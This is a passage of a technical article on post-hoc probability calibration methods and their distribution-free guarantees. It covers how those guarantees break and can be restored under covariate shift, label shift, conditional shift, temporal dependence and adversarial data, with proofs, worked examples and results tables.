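# Post-hoc calibration when data are not independent and identically distributed: which guarantees fail and how they can be restored

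## Post-hoc calibration and its guarantee for independent data

Post-hoc calibration, or recalibration, is a statistical procedure that turns the output of a trained prediction model into probabilities that match observed frequencies, without changing the model itself. The procedure learns a correction from a calibration set, a separate collection of cases with known outcomes, and applies it to every later output. Banks price loans and doctors judge diagnoses with models that output a number between 0 and 1. This number looks like a probability, but it is often unsafe to treat it as one.

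The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on about 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses. The same definition applies to a bank's credit model. Each borrower has features X (income, debts, payment history) and a label Y, which is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise. The model gives each borrower a score f(X) between 0 and 1. It is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p that the score takes, a share p of the borrowers with that score default. In symbols, E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), where the left side is the true frequency of label 1 among inputs with the same score.

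Perfect calibration is a weaker requirement than it may sound. If a bank's customers default at an overall rate of 22%, a forecast of 22% for every customer is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding who gets a loan. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) show in *Distribution-free binary classification* that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it sorts the inputs into groups and gives every input the true frequency of label 1 in its group. A single group gives the constant forecast. If each distinct input has its own group, the forecast is the true probability of default given everything the bank knows. Groupings between these extremes also give calibrated forecasts. The forecasts differ in sharpness, the degree to which they distinguish cases with different outcome frequencies. Perfect calibration is also unattainable in practice, because the bank must estimate even the overall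 default rate from a sample.

The word "calibration" can also describe a sequence of forecasts, a use that becomes important when the data are not independent and identically distributed. The definition above concerns a model and a distribution, so it is a claim about what would happen over endless new borrowers from the same population. Calibration of a sequence requires no population. We group T days by their forecast and compare the average outcome in each group with that forecast. Suppose a forecaster said 30% on ten days, of which four were rainy, and 70% on ten others, of which seven were rainy. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ℓ1 calibration error, which averages the gaps weighted by group size, is 0.05. (Theory papers often multiply by the number of rounds, which here gives 1.) This error can be computed from the record alone and is meaningful even if an opponent chose the outcomes.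 For a model under a distribution, ℓ1 calibration error is the corresponding average over the population, which cannot be computed exactly from a finite record. The rest of this section concerns models under a distribution.

### Why scores are off, and four repairs

A classifier can be accurate and still give bad probabilities. Its accuracy depends only on whether each score falls on the right side of a threshold, so a model that gives 0.99 where 0.7 would be right is no less accurate for it. Van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, list a wrongly specified model, limited data and a shift in the distribution among the causes of biased predictions. The best-known evidence for neural networks comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), who found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that miscalibration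 worsened even as classification error fell. They traced much of the effect to model capacity, normalization and regularization, but could not explain why these improve accuracy while damaging calibration. Miscalibrated networks are usually overconfident, according to *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023).

Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, fits a logistic regression to the scores. The log-odds of a score z are logit(z) = ln(z/(1 − z)), and the recalibrated probability is

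h(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·logit(z)))),

with the two numbers a and b chosen to fit the labels in the calibration set. A value of b near 0 pulls all the probabilities towards each other and a large b drives them to the extremes. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for instance, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81.

Temperature scaling, the version commonly used for neural networks, divides the network's raw outputs by a single positive constant T, the temperature, before they are converted into probabilities. In the two-class case this is Platt scaling with a = 0 and b = 1/T, so the example just given has a temperature of 2. The user picks T to maximise the likelihood of held-out data. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, accuracy stays the same because the ranking of the classes does not change. Guo and his colleagues judged temperature scaling the simplest and fastest of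 the methods they tried, and "surprisingly" often the most effective.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability, rather than assuming a logistic formula. It selects the non-decreasing function closest to the labels in squared error. The algorithm sorts the calibration points by score and starts with each label as its own estimate. Wherever a point or block has a lower average than its neighbour on the left, the algorithm merges the two and gives every point in the merged block the average of their labels. It stops when no average is lower than the one to its left. For example, labels of 0, 1, 0, 1 in order of score become estimates of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. The fitted function is a staircase, and the height of each step is the average label of the points on it.

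Histogram binning (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) is even cruder. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, called bins, and gives all inputs whose scores fall in the same bin one recalibrated probability, the average label of the calibration points in that bin. If 1,000 past borrowers had scores between 0.2 and 0.3 and 140 of them defaulted, every new borrower with a score in that interval receives a default probability of 0.14.

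The choice among the four methods involves a trade-off between assumptions and data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) remark in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the logistic form needs less calibration data because it has only two parameters, but may fit less well than the more flexible methods when data are ample. The methods also differ fundamentally in the guarantees they offer.

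### What a guarantee promises

Since no finite sample gives perfect calibration, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas work with an approximate version. A recalibrated model h is (ε, α)-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − α, its prediction h(X) lies within ε of the true frequency of label 1 among inputs that get that prediction. This probability is over both the draw of the calibration set, which determines h, and the draw of the new input X. In *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) use the term conditional calibration for a stricter form, in which the error is at most ε for all predictions at once, with probability 1 − α over the calibration set alone.

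An example from the same paper shows how the weaker and stricter forms differ. A model outputs 0.2 for 90% of inputs and 0.8 for the other 10%, while the true frequencies are 0.3 and 0.6. The error is 0.1 in the large group and 0.2 in the small one. A randomly chosen input therefore has an error of at most 0.1 with probability 0.9, so the weaker form holds with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, but the stricter form holds only if ε is at least 0.2. The ℓ1 calibration error is 0.11. A bank that cares mainly about its few risky borrowers should ask for the stricter form, because the weaker one allows all the errors above ε to occur among those borrowers.

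Gupta and his co-authors also want the guarantee to be distribution-free, meaning that it must hold for every model f and every distribution P of inputs and labels. The n calibration points and the new case must still be independent draws from the same P, a condition known as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). The guarantee therefore does not apply if the population changes between calibration and use or if one outcome influences the next.

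### No one-to-one map can have it

Platt scaling (with b above 0) and temperature scaling are one-to-one maps, meaning that they never give two different scores the same recalibrated value. Gupta and colleagues prove that no recalibration method that always produces a one-to-one map can be distribution-free calibrated, even asymptotically, so neither method can have this guarantee. Asymptotic calibration requires only that, for some fixed α below 0.5, the error ε shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows, whatever the model and the distribution.

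The proof assumes that a one-to-one method has the guarantee and derives a contradiction. Because the map is one-to-one, the recalibrated value determines the original score, so the true frequency of label 1 is the same given either. Calibration within ε then means that, with probability at least 1 − α, the interval from h(X) − ε to h(X) + ε contains the true frequency of label 1 at the score f(X). This interval is therefore a confidence interval of width 2ε for that frequency, valid for every distribution.

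Now suppose the scores have a continuous distribution, so that no two borrowers share one. Suppose also that we draw a very long list of borrowers from P, then draw the calibration set and the new case at random from this list, with replacement. Each score on the list belongs to a single borrower, so the true frequency of default given the score is that borrower's label, 0 or 1. The confidence interval must be valid for this sampling too, so it must contain the new borrower's label with probability 1 − α. If the list is long enough, a sample of n + 1 borrowers almost never contains the same one twice, and a sample without repeats has the same distribution as one drawn directly from P. The interval must therefore contain the new label with probability 1 − α under P as well.

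Finally, let P be a distribution in which the label is a fair coin flip at every score, so the true frequency is 0.5 everywhere. An interval that contains the true frequency with probability 1 − α and the label with probability 1 − α contains both with probability at least 1 − 2α. When it contains both, it is at least 0.5 wide, because the label is 0 or 1. The average width is therefore at least 0.5 − α for every n, and so is 2ε. At α = 0.1, ε is at least 0.2 however large the calibration set is, so the assumed guarantee, with ε going to zero, is false.

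The theorem does not show that temperature scaling fails on any particular data set, and the good results of Guo and his colleagues stand. A user who knows that the logistic form is right does not need a distribution-free guarantee, but the theorem means that the user has no such guarantee if the form is wrong. The guarantee fails on long lists that look like the coin-flip population but in which every score determines its label. For the coin-flip population itself, a forecast near 0.5 is correct.

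An example from Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates shows the difficulty. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the label be 1 exactly when X lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The constant forecast 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Suppose it is tilted slightly, so that it rises linearly from 0.4995 to 0.5005 as X goes from 0 to 1. Every input now has its own forecast, so the true frequency given the forecast is 0 or 1, and the ℓ1 calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.5, although no decision-maker could tell the two forecasts apart. Measured in two bins, below and above 0.5, the error of the tilted forecast is only 0.00025. The problem is arguably due in part to the definition, which evaluates a continuous forecast at an infinitely fine resolution. The textbook discusses two measures that avoid the jump, the binned error and the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated function, and both allow distribution-free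 confidence bounds. However, as the tilted forecast shows, a small binned error does not guarantee a small ℓ1 error.

Gupta and his co-authors recommend that any recalibration of the scores end with some form of binning. They conjecture that the impossibility extends to every parametric method with continuous output, and they note that the theorem does not apply to isotonic regression, because its output is a step function. The choice of what to average in each bin also matters. In 2019, Kumar, Liang and Ma proposed fitting a Platt-type curve first and then giving each bin the average of the curve's values there. Gupta and Ramdas point out that the guarantee for this procedure is relative to the calibration error of the fitted curve, which for some distributions is as large as possible. Averaging the actual labels instead removes the dependence on the curve.

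### Why binning works

The proof for histogram binning is short, but I go through it in detail because every later repair for data that are not i.i.d. has to replace one of its steps. Suppose there are B bins, fixed before anyone looks at the calibration set. For a bin with N calibration points, let q be the true frequency of label 1 among inputs in the bin, and let q̂ be the average label of the N points. The recalibrated model outputs q̂ for every input in the bin, so its calibration error there is the distance between q̂ and q.

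1. Hold fixed which bin each calibration point fell into, and leave only the labels to chance. The N labels in the bin are then N independent tosses of the same coin, which shows 1 with probability q.
2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, gives the chance of a bad miss. The probability that q̂ differs from q by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²).
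3. Allow each bin a failure probability of α/B. Setting 2·exp(−2Nε²) equal to α/B and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(2B/α) / (2N)).
4. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). With B bins at α/B each, the probability that any bin misses by more than its ε is at most α. This is true for every way the points might have fallen into the bins, so it is true without holding that fixed.
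5. A new input arrives from the same distribution and falls into some bin. Its label is 1 with probability q, by the definition of q, and the model outputs q̂, which is within ε of q. If two bins happen to have the same average, they share one prediction; the true frequency for the merged group lies between the two values of q, and the error still does not exceed ε.

The recalibrated model is therefore (ε, α)-calibrated, where ε is the value for the bin with the fewest points. It also satisfies the stricter form, because step 4 covers all bins together. This holds for any original model. If the scores are pure noise, all bins will have about the same average outcome, and the forecasts will be calibrated but uninformative.

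With 10 bins of 1,000 calibration points each and α = 0.1, ln(2B/α) = ln 200 = 5.298, so ε = √(5.298/2,000) ≈ 0.051. With probability at least 90%, all ten recalibrated probabilities are simultaneously within about five percentage points of the truth. Halving ε requires four times the data. Using 100 bins of 1,000 points each raises ε only to 0.062, because the number of bins enters through a logarithm, but it increases the number of labelled cases needed from 10,000 to 100,000.

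Five points is a loose bound for rare events. A borrower whose bin shows 2% defaults could, as far as the guarantee goes, have a true risk of 7%. Gupta and his co-authors actually use a different inequality in steps 2 and 3, the empirical Bernstein bound, which takes the spread of the labels into account:

ε = √(2V·ln(3B/α)/N) + 3·ln(3B/α)/N,

where V is the variance of the labels in the bin. In the same example a bin with a 2% average has V = 0.0196 and gets an ε of 0.032, while a bin with a 50% average gets 0.071, worse than with Hoeffding. Which of the two inequalities serves better depends on where the probabilities of interest lie.

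Steps 1 and 2 rely on independence. If the outcomes in a bin are positively correlated, the average of N labels is less reliable than an average of N independent labels. Suppose the 1,000 borrowers in each bin are 100 households with ten loans each, and the loans of a household default together or not at all. Then each bin has only 100 independent outcomes, and the correct ε is 0.16, but the bank would still calculate 0.051 from the formula. Step 4 does not require independence, because the union bound holds however strongly the errors in different bins are related.

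The proof first uses the assumption of an unchanged distribution in step 1, where all the labels in a bin share one q. The assumption matters little there, because Hoeffding's inequality also holds for independent labels with different probabilities. If the population drifted while the bank was collecting its calibration set, q̂ would still be close to the average of the different frequencies. The assumption matters more in step 5, where the q of the source (the distribution from which the calibration set came) must equal the q of the target (the distribution on which the bank uses the model). If a recession doubles the default rate in a bin from 10% to 20%, the recalibrated probability is still within 0.051 of 10%, as guaranteed, but it is now about half the true rate. More calibration data from before the recession would only make the estimate of the old rate more precise. The same error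 can occur if each kind of borrower is as risky as before but the mixture of kinds within the bin has changed.

Even with i.i.d. data, the proof fails if we keep adding calibration points and stop once the interval looks narrow enough. The number of points then depends on the labels, but the inequality in step 2 requires a number fixed beforehand. Gupta and colleagues give a bound that holds for all calibration set sizes simultaneously. It is wider only by a factor that grows slowly, roughly like the square root of ln(ln N).

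### Choosing the bins from the same data

So far the bins were fixed in advance. Ten intervals of equal width are an obvious choice but often a poor one, because most borrowers have low scores and the upper bins may be nearly empty, which makes their ε too large to be useful. Zadrozny and Elkan's original method places the boundaries so that every bin receives the same number of calibration points. But the boundaries are then scores from the calibration set, so the same points both define the bins and estimate their frequencies, and step 1 no longer follows as it stands.

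The first remedy was to split the calibration set, using one part to place the boundaries and the other to compute the averages. This restores the proof, but Gupta and Ramdas calculated that the resulting bound requires about 17,500 calibration points for 10 bins and the weaker form of calibration with ε = α = 0.1. They then tested the method on a public data set of 30,000 credit card customers. They trained a logistic regression on 10,000 of them, applied Platt scaling with another 5,000, and drew calibration and test sets from the remaining 15,000 a hundred times. The split method reached the target with 1,000 calibration points, so most of the 17,500 came from the analysis, in which conservative constants multiply from one step to the next. Splitting did make calibration worse, however. With 1,000 calibration points, the error was within 0.05 for about 63% of test cases with splitting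 and about 79% without it.

Their 2021 result removes the need to split. It rests on an old fact about sorted samples. Take an odd number of points with distinct scores and look at the median score. Given its value, the points below it, with their order forgotten, behave exactly like fresh independent draws from the population restricted to scores below that value, and likewise for the points above. The median point itself is the only one that the choice of boundary has spoilt. The argument extends to any number of boundaries taken from the sorted scores. So one may use all the data twice, provided one leaves the B − 1 boundary points out of the averages, and steps 1 to 5 go through with

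ε = √(ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1))),

where n is the size of the whole calibration set and ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. In the example with 10,000 points and 10 bins, the guarantee costs one point per bin and ε stays at 0.051 to within a rounding error. Zadrozny and Elkan's own version, which keeps the boundary points in, has the same guarantee plus a term of 1/⌊n/B⌋. The derivation assumes that scores have a continuous distribution, and a small random perturbation takes care of scores that do not.

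For ε = α = 0.1 and 10 bins, about 1,500 points now suffice in theory for the weaker form and 2,900 for the stricter one. On the credit data, 500 were enough for the weaker form. The gap remains because the guarantee covers every distribution, and most are harder to calibrate on than the credit data.

The number of bins is a matter of judgement, since more bins make forecasts sharper but errors larger. At α = 0.1, Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 calibration points (ε of at most 0.12), 10 for 5,000 (0.08) and 22 for 20,000 (0.06). With only 150 points, they consider it reasonable to use a single bin, which predicts the average label for everyone and is within 0.1 of the true average.

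### Venn-Abers prediction

Isotonic regression chooses its own steps, so there is no number of bins to set, but it looks at the labels in order to choose them, and the proof above does not cover that. Van der Laan and Alaa describe its guarantees as asymptotic and warn of overfitting when the calibration set is small. Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, cite studies in which it produced badly miscalibrated probabilities, and they propose a modification that has an exact guarantee at every sample size. For a new input, add it to the calibration set with the made-up label 0, fit isotonic regression, and read off the value at the new input; call it p0. Then do the same with the made-up label 1 and call the result p1. The forecast is the pair. (This is the version with a separate calibration set. The original also retrains the model with each made-up label.)

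Whichever of the two numbers was computed with the made-up label that turns out to be true is perfectly calibrated, with no ε or α. The proof needs only that the calibration points and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent data, such as draws without replacement from a finite list. With the true label in place, each value of the isotonic fit is the average label of the points that share it. Exchangeability makes the new case equally likely to be any of those points, so its chance of having label 1 is exactly that average.

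One does not know which of the two numbers to use until the outcome is known. A wide gap between p0 and p1 is a sign that the estimate is unreliable, as *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022) notes. Gupta and colleagues tried to prove that the gap can also serve as an error bar around the midpoint, but instead found a reason to doubt it. If all cases are put into one bin, p0 and p1 are the average label with an extra 0 or an extra 1. With 1,000 calibration points the two differ by 0.001, while the average of 1,000 fair coin flips typically misses the true frequency by about 0.016. The chosen number is perfectly calibrated only on average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, and a bank has only one of them. Still, in the experiments of Vovk and Petej, on nine data sets with six kinds of classifier, forecasts built from the pair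 usually did better than both the raw scores and plain isotonic regression. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d., but it fails when the order of the data carries information, as it does for borrowers from before and after a recession.

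## Finding out which assumption has failed

When a bank's recalibrated probabilities no longer match its default rates, the bank has to find out what kind of change has occurred, because a repair that suits one kind can make the forecasts worse under another. Each of the six departures below invalidates steps 1 and 2 of the binning proof (which assume independent labels with one frequency), step 5 (which assumes an unchanged distribution), or all three steps.

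### Six departures

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of the label given the input stays the same. Suppose a bin holds salaried borrowers, of whom 10% default, and self-employed borrowers, of whom 30% default. If 80% of the bin is salaried, its default rate q is 14%. The bank then advertises to the self-employed until they make up 70% of the bin. This raises q to 24%, so step 5 fails even though the default rate within each group is unchanged. The shift has less effect on q when borrowers in the bin have similar risks, and it has none when their risks are identical.

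In label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, a clinic might estimate the probability of flu from fever alone. Normally 10% of its patients have flu. Fever occurs in 90% of the patients with flu and in 10% of the others, so half of the feverish patients have flu. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with flu to 40%, then 86% of the feverish patients have it. A model that still gives feverish patients a 50% probability of flu also fails at step 5.

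In conditional shift, the probability of the label given the input changes, for example because a recession makes the same borrowers default more often or a new drug lets more patients with the same scan survive. Step 5 fails again. Label shift also changes this probability (from 50% to 86% in the clinic), but there the new value follows from the new class frequencies by Bayes' rule. Below, conditional shift refers only to changes that do not follow from the class frequencies in this way.

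Dependence over time weakens step 2 first. Suppose each day has the same weather as the day before with probability 0.9, and that it rains on half of all days in the long run. The average of 1,000 consecutive days then typically differs from 50% by about 4.7 percentage points, three times as much as with independent days, so it is only about as precise as the average of 111 independent days. Dependence also affects step 5, because the chance of rain on the next day depends on the last day of the calibration set, and is 90% if that day was rainy.

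If an adversary chooses the outcomes, the proof fails at step 1 because there is no q for the average to estimate. An adversary who can work out the next forecast can pick label 0 when the forecast is 0.5 or higher and label 1 otherwise, so every forecast misses by at least 0.5. Forecasts can also influence outcomes in milder ways without an adversary. For example, when a navigation app forecasts a 90% chance of a jam, enough drivers may avoid the road to keep it clear.

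An adversary can also tamper with the data. A borrower who moves debts to a relative on the day of the application is put in a safer bin even though their risk hasn't changed, which breaks step 5. Tampering with the calibration labels breaks step 1. Flipping 50 of the 1,000 labels in a bin can move its average by 0.05, almost equal to the ε of 0.051 in the earlier example.

In practice, several things often change at once. In four of the eight image-classification tasks in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the class frequencies changed together with something else, such as the scanner, the patient population or the region.

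### What unlabelled data cannot show

Unlabelled cases from the target are usually plentiful. A bank, for example, has this month's applications today but will not know for a year or more who defaults. With enough applications, it can tell whether the inputs or the scores have changed, but not whether the probability of default given the application has changed. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, point out that this limit applies even to someone who knows the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs perfectly.

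A recalibration method that uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target data cannot guarantee a calibration error below 1/4 on every target. Afrin and Shihab (2026) state this as a theorem in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Suppose all target inputs are identical, and the label is 1 with probability 1/4 in one possible world and 3/4 in another. The method gets the same data in both worlds, so it outputs the same probability p. Its calibration errors are |p − 1/4| and |p − 3/4|, which add up to at least 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more.

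The inputs can vary in any way. As long as every input has label probability 1/4 in one world and 3/4 in the other, the average errors in the two worlds still add up to at least 1/2. If the probabilities are 0 and 1 instead, the unavoidable error is 1/2. The argument holds for any sample size, so a million unlabelled cases are no better than a hundred. It also holds when the target has exactly the same input distribution as the source.

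This is a worst case, and practical methods often do better. Garg and his colleagues propose one for estimating accuracy on the target. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's accuracy on the source data. The share of target cases above the same threshold is then the estimate. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They stress that it must fail under some shifts. Its success is evidence about the shifts in those benchmarks, so a bank that relied on it would need a reason to think that its own shift is similar.

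### Arguing from how the data arose

An assumption about the shift can rule out one of the two worlds, but it has to come from outside the unlabelled data. Suppose 42% of the clinic's patients have fever, up from the usual 18%, and there are no test results yet. Under label shift, fever is still present in 90% of patients with flu and 10% of the others, so the share with fever is 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), where π is the new share of flu. Setting this equal to 0.42 gives π = 0.4, and 86% of the feverish patients have flu. Under covariate shift, 50% of them do, as before. Garg and colleagues give an example with two bell curves in which the same source data and unlabelled target data fit both assumptions, and any method that estimates a classifier's error correctly under one gets it wrong under the other.

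To choose between label shift and covariate shift, the clinic has to know why its mix of patients changed, as well as that flu causes fever. If more people catch the same flu in an epidemic, about 90% of them should still have a fever, so label shift is plausible. It can still fail, for instance if a new strain causes less fever or if worried people come in with milder cases. If there is no epidemic but family doctors have started to send every feverish patient to the clinic, selection depends on the symptom alone. This changes how many patients have a fever without changing how often a fever means flu, which is covariate shift.

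Unlabelled data can sometimes refute the label shift assumption. In the clinic example, label shift implies that between 10% and 90% of patients have a fever, so a share of 5% would rule it out. Covariate shift does not restrict the distribution of inputs, so unlabelled data cannot refute it. At most, they can show that the target contains inputs that never occur in the source, in which case the assumption is useless.

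The argument for label shift does not carry over to loans. The income and debts on an application come before any default, so default does not cause them. In a recession, people who looked safe lose their jobs, so the applications of those who default differ from those of earlier defaulters. Suppose everyone's risk doubles and the same kinds of people apply as before. A bank that assumes label shift will conclude from the unchanged applications that the default rate is unchanged, and one that assumes covariate shift will leave the weights on past borrowers unchanged. Both will keep their old probabilities, which are now half the true risk. Only new labels, or an economic argument about how far risk has risen, can correct them.

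### Tests for a changed input distribution

A two-sample test rejects the hypothesis that two samples come from the same distribution if they differ by more than chance would explain. *Failing Loudly* (2018) notes that kernel tests, a popular type, lose power when each case has many features. Practitioners therefore commonly reduce each case to one or a few numbers before testing.

One way to check whether the input distribution has changed is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, then test it on cases it was not trained on. Its success is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random target case above a random source case. A value near 0.5 means the classifier cannot separate the two samples, and a value of 1 means it separates them completely.

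It takes less work to run the existing model on both samples and compare its outputs. *Failing Conceptually* (2021) describes two versions, one that compares the full scores and one that compares only the predicted classes. Under label shift, the predicted classes are enough to detect the change, provided the model predicts class 1 more often for one true class than for the other. In the clinic, for example, the share of patients with fever changes whenever the share with flu does. If label shift isn't assumed, the comparison can miss a change in the inputs, because the distribution of scores can stay the same.

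Neither test uses labels, so neither can detect the recession that doubles everyone's risk. A bank that finds no difference between old and new applications cannot conclude that its probabilities are still good, because the two-worlds argument still applies. A small sample may also be too weak to reveal a real difference. A significant result is hard to interpret too, because with enough cases the test will detect a change in the mix of borrowers who all have the same risk, which does not harm calibration.

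A bank can miss a calibration failure if it reduces its target labels to one overall frequency. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which half of the scores are 0.25, half are 0.75, and the model is perfectly calibrated on the source. On the target, the label is 1 for 75% of the cases with a score of 0.25 and for 25% of those with a score of 0.75. The distribution of scores is unchanged and the overall frequency of label 1 is still 50%, but the calibration error is 0.5. A bank with labelled target cases should therefore use the labels in more detail. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides separate tests for changes in the inputs, in the labels, in the inputs given the label and in the label given the input, so the bank can test the label shift and covariate shift assumptions separately.

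### How recalibrated models do on shifted data

Afrin and Shihab tested recalibration on language models that grade other models' answers. They used eight of these judges, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, to estimate the probability that an answer was correct for 40 questions in each of eight domains, including school mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. For each judge and each ordered pair of domains (448 transfers), they fitted recalibration maps to 24 labelled cases from the source domain and applied them to 24 cases from the target domain. They also fitted maps to 16 other labelled cases from the target domain. The table gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and label. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25.

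| Method | Labels used | Mean Brier score on target | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | none | 0.414 | – |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from source | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 24 from source | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | 24 from source | 0.336 | 33% |
| Platt scaling with label-shift correction | 24 from source | 0.437 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from target | 0.243 | 9% |
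| Platt scaling | 16 from target | 0.278 | 12% |

Recalibration on the source usually helped, but mainly because the raw scores were so bad. All the source-fitted methods still did worse on average than a constant prediction of 0.5. Much of temperature scaling's lead may come from the way a high temperature pulls every score towards 0.5, which limits the damage from overconfidence. Platt scaling did better with 16 target labels than with 24 source labels, so small samples alone do not explain its poor transfer. With four newer judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose raw scores were better (0.299), source-fitted Platt scaling made the scores slightly worse on average, and worse in 55% of transfers.

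The study also shows that a correction can fail or do harm when its assumption is wrong. When Afrin and Shihab created a pure label shift artificially, the label-shift correction reduced the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. On the real transfers, it was the only method that made the average Brier score worse than that of the raw scores. Reweighting for covariate shift left the score unchanged at 0.362. A classifier trained to separate source from target questions had a median AUROC of 1.0, so the source contained hardly any cases similar to the target that could be given more weight. In an artificial conditional shift, no method without target labels helped. The difference in the judge's accuracy between the two domains was also a poor warning sign. Its correlation with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and 0.09 for answers from a different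 model. With 40 questions per domain, each transfer is noisy, so only the averages are reasonably reliable.

Label-shift corrections do better when the data are constructed to satisfy their assumption. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) created the shift by resampling the data to new class frequencies. Under the strongest shift, calibration error grew for every system on four of five data sets. For most systems, a version of temperature scaling followed by a correction for the new frequencies gave the lowest error.

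In image classification, the loss can be much larger. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added artificial cloud, sensor noise and blur to satellite images and tested classifiers built on 16 pretrained networks. On clean images, the expected calibration error, a binned estimate of ℓ1 calibration error for the predicted class, was about 0.035. Under the heaviest cloud, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across networks, while mean accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.15. Temperature scaling on 400 clean images per data set could not offset this rise in calibration error. Calibration error on clean images also did not help to choose a network, because the ranking under moderate cloud was almost unrelated to the ranking on clean images (a rank correlation of 0.07).

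These clouds were synthetic, but Roschewitz and colleagues studied natural shifts, using 420 image classifiers and ten post-hoc methods. Methods designed for shift did not reliably beat simple ones such as temperature scaling. For single models, calibration under shift did improve when the calibration set also included unrelated pictures of textures, each labelled as equally likely to belong to any class. This often worsened calibration on the source data, which is expected if the added pictures make the model less confident everywhere.

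### Which repair is possible

Once a bank has argued for one of the departures, its options depend on what it can know or observe.

| Departure | What the repair requires | Guarantee then available |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Importance weights, known or estimated from unlabelled target inputs, and source cases that resemble all target cases | (ε, α)-calibration on the target if the weights are known and bounded; only asymptotic calibration if they are estimated consistently |
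| Label shift | The new class frequencies, known or estimated from unlabelled target scores | Approximate calibration on the target, with an added error from the estimated frequencies |
| Conditional shift | Labelled target cases, or a justified limit on how the label probabilities can change | The binning guarantee again, given i.i.d. target labels; otherwise only a bound for shifts within the limit |
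| Dependence over time | A limit on how strong and lasting the dependence is; under drift, also a supply of recent labels | Approximate calibration with a larger ε, which also depends on the speed of any drift |
| Outcomes chosen by an adversary | Each outcome after its forecast, and forecasts with a random component | ℓ1 calibration error of the sequence that shrinks as rounds accumulate; no promise about any single forecast |
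| Inputs altered by an adversary | A limit on how far the adversary can change an input | A bound that holds for every change within the limit |
| Calibration labels altered by an adversary | A limit on the share of altered labels in each bin | The binning guarantee, with ε increased by that share |

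## Reweighting when the inputs or the class frequencies change

Covariate shift and label shift each leave one part of the distribution unchanged, so old cases can still inform the new forecasts. Weighting some old cases more heavily than others corrects for either shift by making the calibration set resemble the target distribution.

### A weighted average in each bin

Suppose a hospital predicts whether patients will be readmitted within a year. One bin holds 1,000 calibration patients, of whom 800 live with family and 200 live alone. The score ignores this difference, but 20% of the first group and 80% of the second are readmitted, so the bin's true frequency is 0.32. A second hospital adopts the model, and 20% of its patients in the bin live with family while 80% live alone. The risk in each group is unchanged, but the bin's true frequency is now 0.68. Histogram binning on the first hospital's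 records would still give 0.32.

The importance weight of an input, w(x), is the number of times likelier it is under the target than under the source. If the bin holds the same share of all patients in both hospitals, the weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for patients who live with family and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for those who live alone. In the target, each input in the bin turns up w(x) times as often as in the source, and its probability of label 1 is unchanged. The target frequency is therefore the source average of w(X)·Y in the bin, divided by the source average of w(X) in the bin. Replacing both averages with sums over the calibration points in the bin gives the weighted bin average

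q̂ = Σ w(Xᵢ)·Yᵢ / Σ w(Xᵢ).

If the sample matches the two rates exactly, patients who live with family contribute 160 × 0.25 = 40 to the numerator and 800 × 0.25 = 200 to the denominator. Those who live alone contribute 160 × 4 = 640 and 200 × 4 = 800. The result is 680/1,000 = 0.68, the correct value. If the bin were twice as common in the second hospital, all its weights would double and the factor of two would cancel, so only the relative weights within a bin matter.

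Gupta and colleagues tried the method on artificial data with three features, each uniform between 0 and 1 in the source and tilted towards 1 in the target. They trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and recalibrated it with 7,840 source points in 10 bins, using estimated weights. On the target, the raw scores had a binned calibration error of 0.023. Ordinary histogram binning, which ignores the shift, raised this to 0.047, while weighted binning lowered it to 0.017. They also tried a variant that scales by the bin's share of unlabelled source and target inputs instead of dividing by the sum of the weights. Its error was about 0.05, so the division seems to matter in practice. They offer this single simulation as a proof of concept.

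### What known weights guarantee

The weighted average has a distribution-free guarantee if the user knows the weights exactly and they all lie between two positive numbers L and U. Gupta and his co-authors prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the weighted average in every one of B bins is within

ε = c·(U/L)²·√(B·ln(6B/α) / (2n))

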